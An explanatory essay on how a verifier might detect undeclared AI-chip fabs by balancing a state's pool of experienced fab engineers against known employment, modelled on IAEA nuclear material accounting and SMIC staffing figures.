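# Counting chip engineers to detect undeclared chip factories

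## The question, and what a reader needs to know about chip factories

An agreement to limit AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI systems, would be worth little unless each side could tell whether the other was secretly making extra chips. Chips are made in factories called fabs, and such an agreement would presumably require each state to declare, or report, the fabs it has. An undeclared fab is one that a state hasn't reported. A verifier, such as an international inspectorate or the other side's intelligence service, could look for undeclared fabs by counting engineers. Every fab needs people who have done the work before, and there are few enough of them that the verifier could try to estimate how many a state has, subtract those whose employers it knows, and ask where the rest work.

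Suppose a state has three declared fabs and reports that 6,000 experienced engineers work in them. The verifier estimates that the whole country has 10,000 such engineers, and can place another 3,500 in known jobs at machine makers, universities and other firms. That leaves 500 unaccounted for. If a secret fab big enough to matter would need about 500 engineers, the verifier has a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't have proof. The country might have only 9,500 such engineers, in which case the gap would come entirely from an estimate that was about 5 percent too high.

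### What a fab does

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Machines coat the wafer with a film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away material along the pattern, and fire in traces of other elements that change how the silicon conducts. Then they start on the next layer. An advanced chip needs about a thousand steps, which take two to four months. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. The largest plants start more than 100,000 wafers a month.

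A process node, such as 7 nanometres (nm), is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once gave the size of a real feature on the chip, but *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains that it no longer does, and suggests reading it like "4G" or "5G". A smaller number still means more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, in the same area. New nodes spread slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had a 7 nm-class process in volume production in 2018. Samsung followed in 2019, Intel in 2021, and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, in 2023.

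Some of the chips on every wafer don't work. Yield is the share that do, and it affects a fab's output as much as the number of wafers does. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month gets 12,000 working chips at a yield of 20 percent, and 36,000 at 60 percent, with the same machines and silicon. So a hidden fab whose staff can't work out why their wafers fail is a much smaller threat than its floor space suggests.

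AI chips also differ a good deal in computing power. To add them up, analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A weaker chip counts as a fraction of one. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the H100 as a processor surrounded by six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (five in some versions). A secret fab that made only the processor would still need a source of memory and a plant to package the two together.

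### The engineers who keep it running

The count covers process, equipment and yield engineers. A process engineer is responsible for one group of steps, such as etching, and sets the recipe for it, which specifies the gases, pressure, temperature and duration. At the start of a shift, she might see from the overnight measurements that the lines on one batch are slightly too wide. She then has to decide whether to let the batch continue or scrap it, and whether to change the recipe before the next batch arrives.

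Equipment engineers are responsible for the machines. When an etcher trips an alarm, they find the worn part, have technicians replace it, and run test wafers until the machine matches its neighbours again. This can take a while because two machines of the same model rarely behave identically. Yield engineers start with wafers that have failed a test. The pattern of dead chips, such as a ring around the edge or a streak across the middle, can suggest the cause. Much of their work is comparing bad wafers with good ones to find which machine only the bad ones went through.

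Other people in and around a fab are easier to replace or do a different job. Operators load and move wafers, which modern plants have largely automated. Technicians maintain and repair equipment by following written procedures. Chip designers design the circuits, often at a separate company (Nvidia designs chips and owns no fab), and even a very good designer may not know how to keep an etcher stable. A national total of "semiconductor workers" is therefore not much use to a verifier. The verifier needs to count the experienced pool, meaning the people in a state who have done process, equipment or yield engineering in a production fab and could do it again without long training.

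That pool grows slowly. Grunewald and Phenicie list talent among the key inputs to China's chip industry, alongside machines and money, because running a fab takes tacit knowledge that people gain over years. Learning takes this long partly because results come slowly. If a wafer needs three months to get through the plant, an engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time for the final electrical test. Measurements along the way give her earlier feedback, but she still gets through only a few full cycles of changing a step and seeing the final result each year. Engineers also have few places to learn. Most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process. Probably two or three plants support that process, according to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence.

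SMIC's 7 nm process came five years after TSMC's, partly because SMIC needed time to learn and partly because it couldn't buy some of the machines its rivals could. A state that wanted to staff a second, secret production line would have to take people from its existing lines, hire abroad, or wait for new engineers to learn.

### Why a verifier would want the check

Existing proposals for limiting AI chips depend on knowing where new chips come from. The most relevant is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16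 Nvidia H100 chips (16 H100e), worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections (visits that one side can demand to a site it suspects). It would track new chips as they are produced, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because so few companies make them.

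Sixteen is a small number beside a fab's output. The invented wafer above, at a yield of 50 percent, would carry 30 working chips.

A draft treaty on the book's website covers production in more detail. Its notes propose to begin with high-bandwidth memory, the fabrication of the processor, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. They also include the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The notes are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing for many. The worry is that a state might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave. Even a ban on all new AI chips would require monitoring fabs to confirm that each one had shut or was making only other kinds of chip.

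*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario rather than a draft treaty. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan, they regulate chips so that each knows where all of them are and neither can cheat. A short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives the target as tracking 98.5 percent of chips through audited locations called "whitesites". It also reports an assumption that untrackable computing power will stay out of reach for ten years. Calculating the percentage tracked requires knowing the total number of chips, and an undeclared fab would add to that total without outsiders noticing.

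The likelihood of an undeclared fab depends partly on how hard the chip supply chain is to copy in secret. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the AI chip supply chain hard to replicate clandestinely, which seems right for the most advanced chips, since they depend on one maker of EUV machines and one dominant manufacturer. This is less clearly true for a country that is building a second supply chain at home. SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV machines. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy while it tried to build its own "chip stack", though he thought it was many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As a state makes more of its own machines, outsiders learn less from tracking machine exports.

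Engineers offer a partly separate line of evidence. A government with enough money can order equipment faster than it can develop engineers with ten years of experience in a fab, and the engineers it already has tend to appear in records kept for purposes other than inspection. The check would also have to apply to both the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

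### Where talks between the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the two countries have no binding agreement on AI, and nothing they have jointly announced would limit chip production or let inspectors into a fab.

The United States and China have held talks and issued statements on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described that statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes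 both announcements, which match closely except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chip production did not come up as a subject for the dialogue. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump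 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even the September arrangements may have stalled. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, calls their status unclear and notes that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Having foreign officials count a country's engineers would be much more intrusive than anything under discussion. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and they propose building up to it in stages,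 starting with transparency measures.

### The workforce balance

The workforce balance is the experienced pool minus everyone whom the verifier can account for, either at declared fabs or in other known work. What is left over is the unexplained gap. As a line of algebra:

G = P − D − K

Here G is the unexplained gap, P is the size of the experienced pool, D is the number of its members at declared fabs, and K is the number known to be retired or in other work. In the invented state, the gap is 10,000 − 6,000 − 3,500 = 500. An error of one engineer in any input changes the gap by one. A small gap does not guarantee that the state has declared every fab. If the verifier has missed 500 people in the pool, a secret fab with 500 engineers leaves a gap of zero.

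To judge how large a gap would matter, the verifier first needs the staffing ratio, the number of workers of a given type that a fab employs per thousand wafer starts per month. Multiplying this ratio by the capacity of the smallest undeclared fab that would matter gives the smallest hidden workforce worth looking for. The verifier also needs P and K, which come from public sources, and the flows of graduates and leavers that change P from year to year. The state supplies the initial figure for D, which the verifier has to test. The last input is the standard error (σ) of the gap, the typical size of the error in the estimate.

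No published study that computes this balance for chip fabs has come to light, though one may exist. The nearest work includes *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a broader survey from Oxford that lists personnel first among its verification methods and covers controls on staff, access to staff and the use of human inspectors. Scher and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI researchers. They argue that a ban on dangerous AI research would be easier to verify because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so a verifier could interview researchers and check what they are working on. Neither work adds up a country's fab engineers and subtracts the known ones. Worked figures for the balance therefore only illustrate the method, and a gap in them is not evidence that any real country has a secret fab. Nuclear inspectors have used the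 same method of subtraction on uranium and plutonium for decades.

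## The accounting model taken from nuclear safeguards

The nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept "safeguards", which are reports and inspections used to check whether civilian uranium and plutonium are going into bombs. Much of this work is bookkeeping. Plant operators record how much material they hold, and inspectors check those records against their own measurements.

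### The material balance

The bookkeeping begins with a boundary. The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, defines a material balance area as one where the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. The area may be a whole plant or part of one. At the start of a period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the material present. During the year it records what comes in and what goes out, and at the end it takes another inventory. The opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments is the amount that should be there. The difference between this amount and the one the operator measures is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

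MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 118 kg, MUF is 2 kg.

Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Some plants keep all their material in sealed items, such as the fuel assemblies at a power station. Inspectors can count these and read their serial numbers, so MUF should be exactly zero. If the records list 200 assemblies and inspectors find 199, someone has made a mistake or taken one. Other plants handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. Operators have to weigh it and analyse samples, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure.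 At a bulk plant, the IAEA expects MUF to differ from zero even when nothing has gone missing. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

The measurement errors behind this can be random or systematic. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging a hundred weighings of the same drum reduces it about tenfold. Systematic error stays the same each time. If the scale reads half a percent low, the average of a hundred weighings is also half a percent low. The operator can reduce this error by testing the scale against a known weight.

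### Why a loss must be about 3.3σ

The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. Inspectors want a high detection probability (the chance of noticing that someone has removed that much) and a low false-alarm rate (the chance that the figures point to missing material when nobody has taken any). These aims conflict more as measurement error grows.

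Suppose the typical errors on the fuel plant's four quantities are 1, 2, 2 and 1 kg, and that these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of MUF is σ = √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.2 kg.

If nobody has taken anything, MUF will scatter around zero. The inspectors choose a threshold T and raise an alarm whenever MUF exceeds it. On a bell curve, only 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645σ above the centre, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent requires

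T = 1.645σ

Now suppose that someone has taken an amount L. MUF has the same spread as before, but it is centred on L. For 95 percent of results to exceed the threshold, L has to be 1.645σ above it:

L = T + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

So a loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error for inspectors to catch it 95 percent of the time with a 5 percent false alarm rate. At the fuel plant, that is about 10.4 kg, somewhat more than one significant quantity. A stricter limit on false alarms makes the detectable loss larger: at 1 percent, which the glossary gives as a typical rate, the multiple rises from 3.29 to 3.97.

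Taking a smaller amount is still risky. A thief who takes exactly 1.645σ, or 5.2 kg at this plant, has a one in two chance of setting off the alarm. A state that fears the consequences of getting caught might well not accept those odds.

### A large reprocessing plant

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent of the plutonium throughput when such a plant closes its material balance, based on operating experience in the 1970s. These plants handle so much plutonium that even a 1 percent error is a large amount.

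In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out what 1 percent would mean at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. His paper, for a Washington group called the Nuclear Control Institute, asked whether safeguards on bulk plants were effective. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited it 15 years later. With one physical inventory a year, Miller put the smallest loss that the accounts could reliably detect at 246 kg of plutonium. This figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg:

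σ ≈ 0.01 × 7,500 kg = 75 kg

L ≈ 3.29 × 75 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require cutting the error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of throughput. With an error of 75 kg, a loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons. The goal for separated plutonium was to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month. The agency knew about the problem, and according to Lyman it had adopted a looser target based on what measurements at the time could detect. By 1991 the looser target had apparently disappeared from the agency's criteria. Lyman suggests that dropping it may have served to conceal how poorly the accounts could detect losses.

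One remedy is to take inventories more often. If the error stayed at 1 percent of throughput, a monthly balance at Rokkasho would have a standard error of about 6 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 21 kg. But a patient thief would take a little each month, so the inspectors would also have to add up the monthly balances. If the twelve monthly errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard error for the year is about 22 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, it is 75 kg, the same as with a single annual inventory.

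The IAEA supplements accounts with seals and cameras. Some operators also use near-real-time accounting, which estimates the material in each piece of equipment almost continuously. Lyman doubts that this accounting works as well as operators claim, and cites the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain. A pipe there leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounts gave the first sign of the loss in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department found that the amount received did not match the amount sent.

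### The Tokai discrepancy

At the Tokai reprocessing plant, north of Tokyo, most of an apparent loss of plutonium turned out to be an accounting problem, whereas Thorp's plutonium had leaked onto the floor. On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its tally of the plutonium extracted at Tokai since 1977 was 206 kg short. It denied that anyone had illicitly removed any, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time, so the shortfall was about 3 percent. The newspaper Dawn reported it as enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

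The science ministry's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (MEXT, 2003) explains that the 206 kg was a running total of shipper/receiver differences, so it was not MUF in the strict sense. Power stations had used computer codes to estimate how much plutonium was in the fuel they sent. Tokai measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel and found less. A working group of the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator looked for the reasons and found errors in the codes and plutonium that had decayed while the fuel was in storage. The plant had also underestimated how much plutonium was stuck to pieces of metal cladding that it threw away before measuring.

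On 1 April the ministry cut the discrepancy to 59 kg and attributed the earlier figure to a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman reports that, of the other 147 kg, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium and 12 kg was on the discarded cladding. The ministry finalised its figures after the IAEA reviewed them. The agency had been working on the problem since at least 1996, when it agreed with Japan to take random samples from the waste tanks. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in January 2003 that it "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted" (UN News, *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*).

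There is no sign that anyone stole plutonium from Tokai. Still, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and Lyman finds it unclear how Japan could get such precise figures when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure. The gap shrank mainly because people found entries that had been missing from the accounts. A gap in a count of engineers could shrink similarly if the verifier learned that some of the missing people had died, moved abroad or gone to work for a machine maker.

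Sometimes a discrepancy can be settled only by physical inspection. At a fuel fabrication plant on the same site, MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that this was powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Its instrument for measuring the powder in place had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of 8 kg. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. Recovering the powder and replacing old equipment cost $100 million, and MUF did not fall below 10 kg until November 1996.

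### Putting engineers into the balance

The same equation works for people, with a few substitutions.

| Nuclear accounting | Counting engineers |
|---|---|
| Material balance area (the site) | One declared fab, or the whole state |
| Opening inventory (the stock) | The experienced pool at the last count |
| Receipts (the inflow) | Newly experienced engineers and arrivals from abroad |
| Shipments and losses (the outflow) | Departures abroad, deaths, and people whose skills have lapsed |
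| Closing inventory | Engineers at declared fabs or in other known situations |
| Material unaccounted for | The unexplained gap |
| Significant quantity | The smallest hidden workforce that would matter |

The pool P in the workforce balance is the last count plus the inflow (I) minus the outflow (O), so the balance becomes

G = (P₀ + I − O) − (D + K)

where P₀ is the pool at the last count and G, D and K are, as before, the gap, the engineers at declared fabs and the engineers known to be elsewhere. In the invented state from the introduction, the last count might have found 9,600 experienced engineers. If another 700 have since gained enough experience and 300 have left the pool, the total is now 10,000 and the gap is still 500. An engineer who retires at home stays in the pool, because she could go back to work. She moves from D to K and the gap doesn't change.

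At a declared fab, counting engineers resembles counting sealed fuel assemblies. Each engineer has a name and an employment history, and inspectors can compare the staff list with the people on site. The national pool is more like plutonium in a pipe, which has to be measured. No state keeps a list of everyone who could run an etcher, so the verifier has to estimate P from surveys, company reports and graduation figures, all of which contain errors. The whole calculation is therefore a bulk balance, even though engineers can be counted individually. The 3.3σ rule applies here too, so detecting a hidden workforce of 500 would require a standard error of no more than about 150 engineers.

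Systematic error is probably the bigger worry. A survey of a small sample of firms has random error, which a larger sample would reduce. But if the survey puts yield engineers and chip designers in one category, the count of yield engineers will be wrong every year, probably in the same direction. The verifier could check for this kind of error by applying the method to a company or country whose engineers it can count directly, much as one tests a scale against a known weight.

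The IAEA glossary distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft of nuclear material from a bulk plant. The thief can let the accounts show the loss and hope that inspectors attribute it to measurement error, or he can leave the accounts unchanged, so that they list material that is no longer there. Inspectors can discover the second method only by measuring the containers. A state with a secret fab could likewise hope that the missing engineers fall within the error on the national count, or it could keep them on the staff lists of declared fabs where they no longer work.

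### Where the analogy breaks down

The amount of plutonium in a storeroom changes only when someone adds or removes it, or through decay at a known rate. The number of experienced engineers can change without a verifier seeing it. A secret fab could open with 300 experienced engineers and 200 graduates, and after some years the graduates would be experienced too, but the verifier would not have seen them join the pool. People can also lose skills, at a rate nobody knows. Experience is also harder to define than a quantity of plutonium. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether someone with 18 months in a fab counts as experienced, and a different cut-off might change a national total by thousands.

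Engineers also change jobs throughout the year. A nuclear operator can halt a process, clean out the equipment and measure everything, but a verifier can't pause a country's labour market to count engineers. If one firm's figures date from January and another's from June, an engineer who moved between the two in March may appear twice or not at all. A state could exploit this by moving staff between sites ahead of inspections. Nuclear inspectors have met a similar trick, in which plants lend each other material so that it is counted twice, and one response is to inspect several plants at once. That would work for declared fabs, but it wouldn't fix the national estimate.

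Part-time work causes a different problem, because an engineer can split a week between two sites, while a drum of plutonium can only be in one place. If 1,250 engineers at declared fabs each spent two days of a five-day week at a secret plant, the plant would have the equivalent of 500 full-time staff. A headcount would not catch this, because all 1,250 do work where the state says they work and inspectors can meet every one of them, so the unexplained gap is zero. The inspectors would have to check hours as well, or notice that the declared fabs had more engineers than their output seemed to require.

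Engineers can also lie. An engineer might falsely tell an inspector that she has worked at the same declared fab for six years, because her employer told her to and she could go to prison for telling the truth. But engineers' ability to talk may help the verifier more than it hurts, since they leave, complain, post their careers online and occasionally defect. They are also easier to tell apart than grams of plutonium. A verifier who finds that a well-known lithography specialist stopped publishing two years ago can ask about her by name, whereas inspectors at a reprocessing plant can't ask where a particular gram has gone. These leads don't make the national estimate more accurate, but they may help explain a gap.

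### Undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear accounting also differs in its purpose, which is to check material that a state has declared, at places it has declared. If a state mined uranium in secret and used it in a secret reactor, the books at every declared plant could still balance.

This happened in a less extreme form in Iraq. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts how safeguards inspections largely missed an extensive clandestine nuclear programme there, which came to light in 1991. The IAEA's standard agreements already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including undeclared material, but inspectors lacked a good way of finding what a state had not declared. The agency began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose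 to accept.

A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its exports of specialised equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in a room with cotton cloths and analyse particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may show that someone has handled plutonium or enriched uranium there. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that national intelligence agencies with satellites and spies also pass information to the IAEA, which can then investigate a suspect site.

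Baker finds that the earlier system, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging, though it wouldn't include undiscovered failures, and few states have tried to cheat under the stronger rules. Lyman notes that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the protocol doesn't ensure that inspectors will discover every undeclared activity.

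The workforce balance would therefore use accounting for a job that the IAEA mostly does with other methods. This might be possible because P doesn't depend on the state's declaration. Many of the engineers in a secret fab will have studied at known universities or worked at known companies, where the verifier can count them before they disappear from view. By contrast, a secret reactor that runs on secretly mined uranium need not use any declared material. The verifier loses this advantage for anyone it never counted, including people whom the state hid before its first declaration.

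## How many people it takes to run a chip factory

A verifier can use the staffing ratio in two directions: to estimate how many people an undeclared fab would need, and to check whether the staff at a declared fab fit the capacity that the state reported. For N workers and a capacity of C thousand wafer starts per month, the ratio is

r = N / C

A fab with 1,200 workers that starts 30,000 wafers a month has 40 workers per thousand monthly wafer starts. If inspectors find 800 people at another fab with the same ratio, its capacity should be 800 / 40 = 20 thousand wafers a month. But two fabs seldom have the same ratio.

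### What SMIC reports

Publicly traded companies have to publish some of the figures. Three Chinese wafer makers, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip, trade on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Shanghai Securities News' *SSE STAR Market Drives China's Integrated Circuit Industry*. SMIC is a good place to start because it has published both its staff numbers and its capacity.

SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) lists 19,952 employees at the end of 2025: 16,113 in operations and production, 2,403 in research and development, 1,183 in support jobs and 253 in sales. SMIC puts its capacity at more than 1 million wafers a month. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun for a more exact figure of 1.059 million.

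Those are "8-inch equivalent" wafers. SMIC runs both older 8-inch lines and modern 12-inch (300 mm) ones, and to add them up it counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 smaller ones, because it has (12/8)² = 2.25 times the area. In 12-inch wafers, SMIC's capacity is 1,059,000 / 2.25, or about 471,000 a month. The staffing ratio is therefore

19,952 / 471 ≈ 42.4

Someone who forgot the conversion would get 18.8 and badly underestimate how many people a modern fab needs.

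The same sources allow an estimate for the year before. SMIC had 2,330 research staff at the end of 2024, 12.1 percent of its workforce, so it employed about 19,260 people in total (between about 19,180 and 19,340, because the percentage is rounded). TrendForce reports that capacity grew by about 111,000 8-inch wafers a month during 2025, which implies a capacity at the end of 2024 of about 948,000 8-inch wafers a month, equivalent to about 421,000 12-inch wafers a month.

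| SMIC staff | Number | Capacity (12-inch equivalent wafer starts per month) | Staff per thousand wafer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, end of 2024 | about 19,260 | 421,000 | 45.7 |
| All staff, end of 2025 | 19,952 | 471,000 | 42.4 |
| Without research staff, end of 2025 | 17,549 | 471,000 | 37.3 |
| Operations and production only, end of 2025 | 16,113 | 471,000 | 34.2 |

The ratio is 42.4 or 34.2, depending on which staff are included. The lower figure is the better guide for a fab that only makes chips, since a company can do its research and sales elsewhere. But both figures come from one company, which is weak evidence for a ratio that a verifier would apply to a whole country.

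### How many of them are engineers

SMIC's 16,113 production staff include operators and technicians as well as engineers, but the company does not say how many of each. The best available guide to the split comes from the United States. In *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hunt (2022) used census surveys to break down the 185,000 people in American semiconductor manufacturing by occupation. Just under a third were engineers, excluding software developers.

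Hunt thinks this is too low for an advanced fab, because the census category also covers makers of simpler electronic parts. Almost half of TSMC's employees in 2018 had a master's degree or doctorate, so Hunt suggests that engineers may make up half the staff of leading-edge fabs. This inference is rough, since people with a master's degree can do other jobs and many good engineers don't have one.

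If engineers make up between a third and a half of SMIC's production staff, SMIC has 5,400 to 8,100 engineers, or 11 to 17 per thousand wafer starts. As a crude check, SMIC's education figures show about 6,130 employees with a master's degree or a doctorate outside its research department. If all of them, and nobody else, were engineers, the ratio would be 13 per thousand wafer starts.

The two ends of that range are 2,700 people apart, but a search for 500 hidden engineers can tolerate an error of only about 150. A verifier would therefore need staff lists, because a ratio like this couldn't estimate the number of engineers at declared fabs closely enough. The ratio is more useful for noticing when a list is far too long or too short for the fab.

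Some of these engineers are also too new to count as experienced. SMIC says it is hiring more recent graduates, and 41 percent of its research staff are under 30. If a quarter of production engineers were still learning the job, there would be 8 to 13 experienced engineers per thousand wafer starts.

### People who aren't on the payroll

A company's headcount leaves out people who work in its fabs for other employers. The makers of lithography machines and etchers send their own engineers to install the equipment, and often keep some near large customers to repair it. Agencies may supply cleaners, operators and technicians. SMIC's figure of 19,952 covers only its own employees, though its annual report says the company also buys technical services from suppliers and lists a shortage of "service supports" among its risks.

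If there were one outside worker for every ten SMIC employees, the real ratio would be 46.6 rather than 42.4. Leaving these workers out affects the engineer count more than the total if most of them are equipment engineers. A company that employs 6,000 engineers and relies on 600 outside equipment engineers would depend on 6,600 engineers.

A verifier might underestimate how many engineers a fab needs, because the payroll figures come from fabs that also have outside help. It might also count a machine maker's engineers under "other known work" when they work full-time at an undeclared fab. Export controls affect the size of both errors. If foreign suppliers can't service a Chinese fab's machines, the fab needs more engineers of its own, or a Chinese supplier has to provide them.

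### Why the ratio varies between fabs

Most of the variation comes from how much work each wafer takes. If an older design needs only half of the roughly one thousand steps in an advanced chip, the same machines and people can make about twice as many wafers, and the ratio halves. SMIC publishes one total for all its fabs, so its ratio mixes its 7 nm production with much older processes. Its current development projects include display drivers and car electronics on a 180 nm process. A fab that made only 7 nm AI chips would probably have a higher ratio than 42.4.

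SMIC's 8-inch lines may push the average the other way. The factor of 2.25 adjusts for wafer area, but a machine needs about as much attention whichever wafer size it handles, and an 8-inch line has to process 22,500 wafers to match the area of 10,000 12-inch ones. Older 8-inch lines also tend to rely more on people to carry wafers between machines. SMIC gets 23 percent of its wafer revenue from its 8-inch lines, so a company with the same products but only 12-inch lines would probably need fewer people for the same wafer area.

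Working hours also affect the ratio. A fab runs all 168 hours of the week, so keeping one post filled takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays, illness and training are included. If everyone works 48 hours, the post takes 3.5 people before those allowances. Two otherwise identical fabs could therefore have ratios about 17 percent apart because one has a longer working week.

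A new fab looks overstaffed because it has to hire and train people before it reaches full output. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract manufacturer, was rapidly raising production at its second 12-inch fab in Wuxi during 2025, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Its other fabs were so busy that average use of both its 8-inch and 12-inch lines stayed above 100 percent of capacity. Use can exceed 100 percent because stated capacity assumes a certain product mix and repair time, and a fab can do better than those assumptions.

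Using wafers shipped would avoid those assumptions but make the ratio depend on demand. SMIC shipped 7.1 million wafers in 2022 and 5.9 million in 2023 (in 8-inch equivalents). If it had kept the same staff, workers per wafer shipped would have risen by 21 percent without any change in how many workers its fabs needed.

Memory makers are harder to compare with SMIC. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and the basis of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. It has three 12-inch fabs in Hefei and Beijing, and its listing sponsor told the Shanghai exchange in December 2025 that their combined capacity was the largest in China and the fourth-largest in the world. CXMT designs its own chips, whereas SMIC mostly makes chips designed by other companies, so a ratio based on CXMT's whole payroll would count chip designers as well as fab staff.

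### A fixed crew and a per-wafer term

A single ratio implies that a fab with half the capacity needs half the staff, which is unlikely to be true. Even a small fab has to do lithography, etching, deposition (coating the wafer with films), cleaning and measurement, and needs someone who understands each of them on every shift. If it doubles its output, it needs more etchers and more people to maintain them, but it doesn't need a second expert on every recipe. A better formula has a fixed crew F and a per-wafer term v:

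N = F + vC

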